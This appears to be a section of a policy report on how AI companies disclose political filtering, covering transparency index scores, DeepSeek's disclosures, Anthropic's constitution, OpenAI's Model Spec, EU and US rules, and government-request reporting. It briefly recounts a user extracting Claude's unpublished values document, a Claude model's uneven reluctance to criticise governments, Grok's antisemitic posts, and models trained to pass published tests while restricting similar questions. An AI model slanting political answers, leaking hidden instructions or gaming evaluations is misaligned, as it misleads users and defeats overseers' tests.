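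The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of this drop may come from changes to the Index, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project, reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

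The table shows total scores and the share of points that nine of the companies earned on three topics relevant to political answers.

| Company | Total (of 100) | How it acquired data | Size and make-up of data | Rules of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
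| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 75% |

One passage in the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the totals above are the ones that fit its overall average of 40.69. The totals for Meta and Mistral are their 2024 scores minus the drops the paper reports.

A company's home country is a poor guide to how much it discloses. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta, and the two lowest scorers, xAI and the image company Midjourney, are American. Mistral, the only company from the EU, scored no points for training data or rules of behaviour. Companies can also release a model's weights and disclose little else, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some Chinese sources and that their indicators may reflect American assumptions about oversight.

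The scores cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They include some disclosures that companies made later that year, but not newer models or anything published in 2026.

### How DeepSeek earned its points

DeepSeek received three of the four points for rules of behaviour, although R1 gives the Chinese government's line on many subjects. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* lists the evidence for each point:

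- DeepSeek's documentation for programmers gives the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
- A technical paper names helpfulness and harmlessness as aims of R1's training.
- Users can read R1's reasoning.

DeepSeek missed the fourth point because it did not state what R1 may and may not do. A reader of the three disclosures that earned points would not learn that R1 treats Taiwan or Tiananmen differently from other subjects.

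The Index also gave DeepSeek a point for explaining how it processes training data. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, the company lists filters for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement. The document doesn't mention political content, which China's compliance standard also tells developers to filter. DeepSeek also says it looks for statistical biases in the data to reduce their effect on "the model's values", but it doesn't describe those values. The South China Morning Post noted that DeepSeek published the document while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry.

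None of the 100 indicators covers government demands to change a chatbot's answers. The one closest to political filtering concerns whether a company's rules differ between regions. Its sample answer describes a model that omits some political content in the EU to comply with election laws. A company can also earn the point by stating that it has no regional differences. DeepSeek got no point because its documents didn't make clear whether its rules differ.

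All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models. But DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI are among those that do not explain how they number and retire versions, so developers may not know which version they are using. A log would help outsiders trace a change in a model's political answers only if it also covered system prompts and filters.

### Published rules of behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude and is used in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts that in late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the system prompt, but Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that it was part of Claude's training. Anthropic had therefore been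 using unpublished rules for some weeks before it released the full constitution in January 2026.

Under one of those rules, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude is to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The rule could apply to political pressure, such as a secret instruction to help an official stay in office unlawfully. It would be much less likely to stop a small slant in answers about an ordinary election, and it depends on the model identifying what an instruction is for.

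The constitution also has gaps. Anthropic writes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so readers can't tell which parts apply to those models. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* notes that the document does not specify who can change it or must approve changes. Lawfare thought it was not yet clear what the constitution would mean for an average user.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. OpenAI encourages the model to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without any particular agenda.

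However, some of these rules are only defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists each rule's level of authority. The rule to assume an objective point of view was at the user level, and "no topic is off limits" was a guideline, which is lower still. Developers and users can override rules at both levels. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model could therefore probably tell it to avoid a political subject, and customers would need to see the company's system prompt, not just the Model Spec, to find out.

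Publishing a rule doesn't show that the model follows it. The Oversight Board noted that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, but in the Board's tests one Claude model was far more reluctant to criticise repressive governments than permissive ones. Someone who had read only the rule would not have expected this. The result isn't evidence that Anthropic was insincere, because training is imprecise.

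Wan and colleagues found a similar gap for safety measures. Eight of the 13 companies listed the measures they had added in post-training. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well the measures worked, and no company published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. To show that a chatbot follows a political rule, a company would need to publish, for each new version, the questions it asked, the chatbot's answers and the share of answers that broke the rule.

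### What the law requires

Several laws and official programmes now require some disclosure, but none clearly requires a company to tell the public about political filtering.

| Measure | Who receives the information | Could it reveal political filtering? |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | The public | It might show state media among the sources, but not filters or instructions |
| EU technical documentation | The European Commission, on request | It might show how a developer filtered its data |
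| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | Very unlikely, since it concerns safety and catastrophic risks |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Unclear, because the minimum standards are not due until January 2027 |
| US model-testing framework | The government and participating companies | Outsiders cannot tell |

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, to publish a summary of the model's training data. Under the Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. Readers might learn, for example, that a model was trained on a large amount of Xinhua's reporting. But most of the copied state text that Waight and colleagues found was on sites with no known link to the government or the news media. The summary doesn't have to list the websites a developer left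 out, and it would not include system prompts or what raters taught the model to refuse.

Developers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission, including how they selected and filtered their data. The documentation could reveal to the Commission, but not to the public, a rule like China's ban on sources with too much prohibited content.

Many open-weight models are exempt from this second duty unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of weights in use at a time and by the number of text pieces in the training data. For the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, it gives:

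6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

R1's extra training added only about 5% to the computing time, so R1 is probably well below the threshold. DeepSeek may not have to keep technical documentation on R1 for the Commission. It would still have to publish a data summary, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's newer models may be above the threshold.

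The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, which does not require a chatbot to give a complete account of a massacre or protest.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. By the time of the Index, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, xAI had signed part of it, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not. The code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but cannot make them do so. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This might cover a chatbot designed to change many people's political opinions, but probably not one that refuses to discuss a jailed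 dissident.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply fully while secretly instructing its chatbot to protect a politician.

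The main new commitments at the federal level are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. An auditor with access to a company's records might find a political instruction, but an audit limited to safety controls could easily miss it.

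The public knows even less about the US government's framework for testing advanced models before release. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tests include political answers or whether officials can ask for changes to those answers. Federal agencies can request system prompts and details of filters from vendors, but only as customers. China's public registry lists approved services but doesn't describe their restrictions.

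Some US conservatives also want stronger disclosure rules. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that developers should have to publish system specifications and evaluation results so that people can make informed decisions "without government dictating AI values". It points out that people discovered Google's hidden changes to Gemini only because the resulting images were so obviously wrong.

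### What companies report about government requests

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on government requests for users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, according to Asare-Kyei (2026) in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*. The reports include how many requests each company received, how many it complied with, and how many accounts were involved. OpenAI also publishes a policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. The policy sets out how OpenAI evaluates such requests and allows the company to tell the affected user unless the law prohibits it.

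The published counts cover only requests for access to people's conversations, so they would include a ministry's request for a user's chat history but not its request for gentler answers about the president.

American politicians have put pressure on companies in ways these counts would miss. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in 2025 over their chatbots' answers about Trump. A few months earlier, the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Neither politician asked for users' conversations. Bailey announced his campaign publicly, but an official who made the same threat by telephone might leave no public record.

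Social media companies disclose more than chatbot companies do. Meta, Google and X publish some information about government requests to remove content. In 2024, after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. Such disclosure would be harder for chatbot companies in one respect, because one change to a model's training can affect millions of later answers, rather than a single post by a known user.

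### Requests to 16 government agencies

In 2026, the Oversight Board also sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or chatbots' responses, to have a chatbot produce or leave out specific information, or to have it promote or avoid particular views. It also asked for examples of any such contacts and their legal basis.

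| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Had no such information or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of four in India, and the UK's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Had no relevant policy, and would not confirm or deny holding the other information | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Said the request would cost too much, then did not answer a narrower one | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
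| Cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property | India's Election Commission |
| Gave no formal response | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

None of the 16 agencies supplied the information. Twelve said they had no such information or no relevant policy, and an agency that has never contacted an AI company has nothing to hand over. The Election Commission, however, claimed a legal right to withhold information and repeated its refusal when the Board appealed. Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, writes that the requests "were all declined", which does not distinguish between these replies.

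Despite the twelve replies, officials in those governments may still have put pressure on an AI company. An agency can make a request without having a policy on such requests, and an informal conversation may leave no document. The Board also contacted only one agency each in Germany and South Africa. It chose countries that often made requests to social media companies and had workable information laws, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The exercise is good evidence that such requests are hard to investigate, but readers can learn little from it about how common they are.

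The Metropolitan Police cited national security and the prevention of crime, among other reasons. These are reasonable grounds for not disclosing a request for a suspect's conversations, but much weaker grounds for concealing a request to change what a chatbot tells everyone.

### The Oversight Board's proposals

The Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to public use. It also wants them to publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law. Users should get a clear notice naming the restriction and the country concerned when a legal restriction, company policy, government request or informal pressure causes a refusal or influences an answer. Business customers should receive similar information in the model's documentation.

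Disclosing government demands is the most practical of these proposals, because a company can record a demand when it arrives. Disclosure would also help explain a chatbot's behaviour in a way that tests cannot. If a model refuses to criticise a country's leader, a dated request from that country's government would be strong evidence of why.

When an external filter blocks an answer, it is easy to tell the user why. The filter has applied a known rule, so the software can display that rule and name the country whose law requires it. The message might read, "We blocked this answer to comply with Thai law on criticism of the king."

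Notices are much harder to provide when the restriction is in the model's weights. The company should not let the model write the notice, because models can't reliably explain their own refusals. If the company deliberately trained the model to avoid a subject, it could use separate software to recognise that subject and show a fixed message.

Even this would not work for inherited bias, because the company may not know which answers the bias has affected. The proposal to give notice whenever something has "influenced" an answer is also too broad. Laws on defamation, privacy and copyright affect many answers, and users would learn very little from a notice on all of them. A workable rule would cover refusals, deleted text and official phrases that the company had deliberately taught the model. For inherited bias, test results that compare languages and countries would be more informative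 than a notice.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which is a serious concern for training methods and the exact mix of data. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. But a list of government demands reveals nothing about how to build a competing model. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM does not depend on a popular chatbot and sells mainly to businesses, which often ask for such information.

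Security is a better reason to keep some filters secret, since details of how a filter blocks weapons instructions could help people get around it. A company can still disclose that it has such a filter. Eight companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect model weights from theft without revealing much that would help thieves. Political filters also differ because they often block historical facts, and getting around one usually only lets a user read about an event such as a protest.

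Some governments may order a company to keep a demand secret. The company can still publish its general policy and, where the law permits, totals or delayed reports. American companies already report certain national security requests in broad numerical ranges. These measures would achieve little in a country that punishes any mention of its censorship. A company there that said it could not disclose all its restrictions would at least be more accurate than one that promised neutral answers.

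Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule without revealing anything useful, as DeepSeek's one-line system prompt illustrates. If a regulator publishes all its test questions, developers may train their models to answer those questions while still restricting answers to similar ones. An outside tester could keep some of the questions secret, change them regularly and publish them after use.

Few users will read long documents. Willison notes that Claude's constitution is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Journalists and researchers can read such documents for them, but a user whose request has just been refused needs a notice of a sentence or two on the screen. Such notices should be specific, because general warnings about bias have done little to protect people in experiments.

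### A minimum useful disclosure

A short set of public records would cover most of the political restrictions that users now have to guess at:

1. **Government demands.** For each country, the company would give the number of formal and informal requests to change training, prompts, filters or answers, with their subjects, their legal basis and its response.
2. **Deliberate restrictions.** It would list the political subjects on which it blocks answers or teaches a set response, and say whether a law or its own decision is the reason.
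3. **Instructions and changes.** It would publish the full default system prompt of its public chatbot, including instructions that other software adds, with the date of every change.
4. **Test results.** For each new version, it would publish rates of refusal and factual error on matched political questions about several countries, in several languages, with an outside group choosing some of the questions.

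A notice on the screen would link a blocked answer to the relevant entry in the second record.

Each record would help reveal a different kind of influence on a chatbot's answers. A complete record of instructions could have exposed those that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Test results could have revealed that GPT-4o describes China's government more favourably in Chinese, which may have happened without any company or official asking for it. The list of demands would include an official's request for kinder answers about a president, which testers might miss.

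The company should also say so when it has received no demands. Some of the agencies the Board contacted did this by replying that they held no information. If a company leaves the subject out of its report, readers can't tell whether nobody has asked it to change an answer or it has agreed to keep the request secret.
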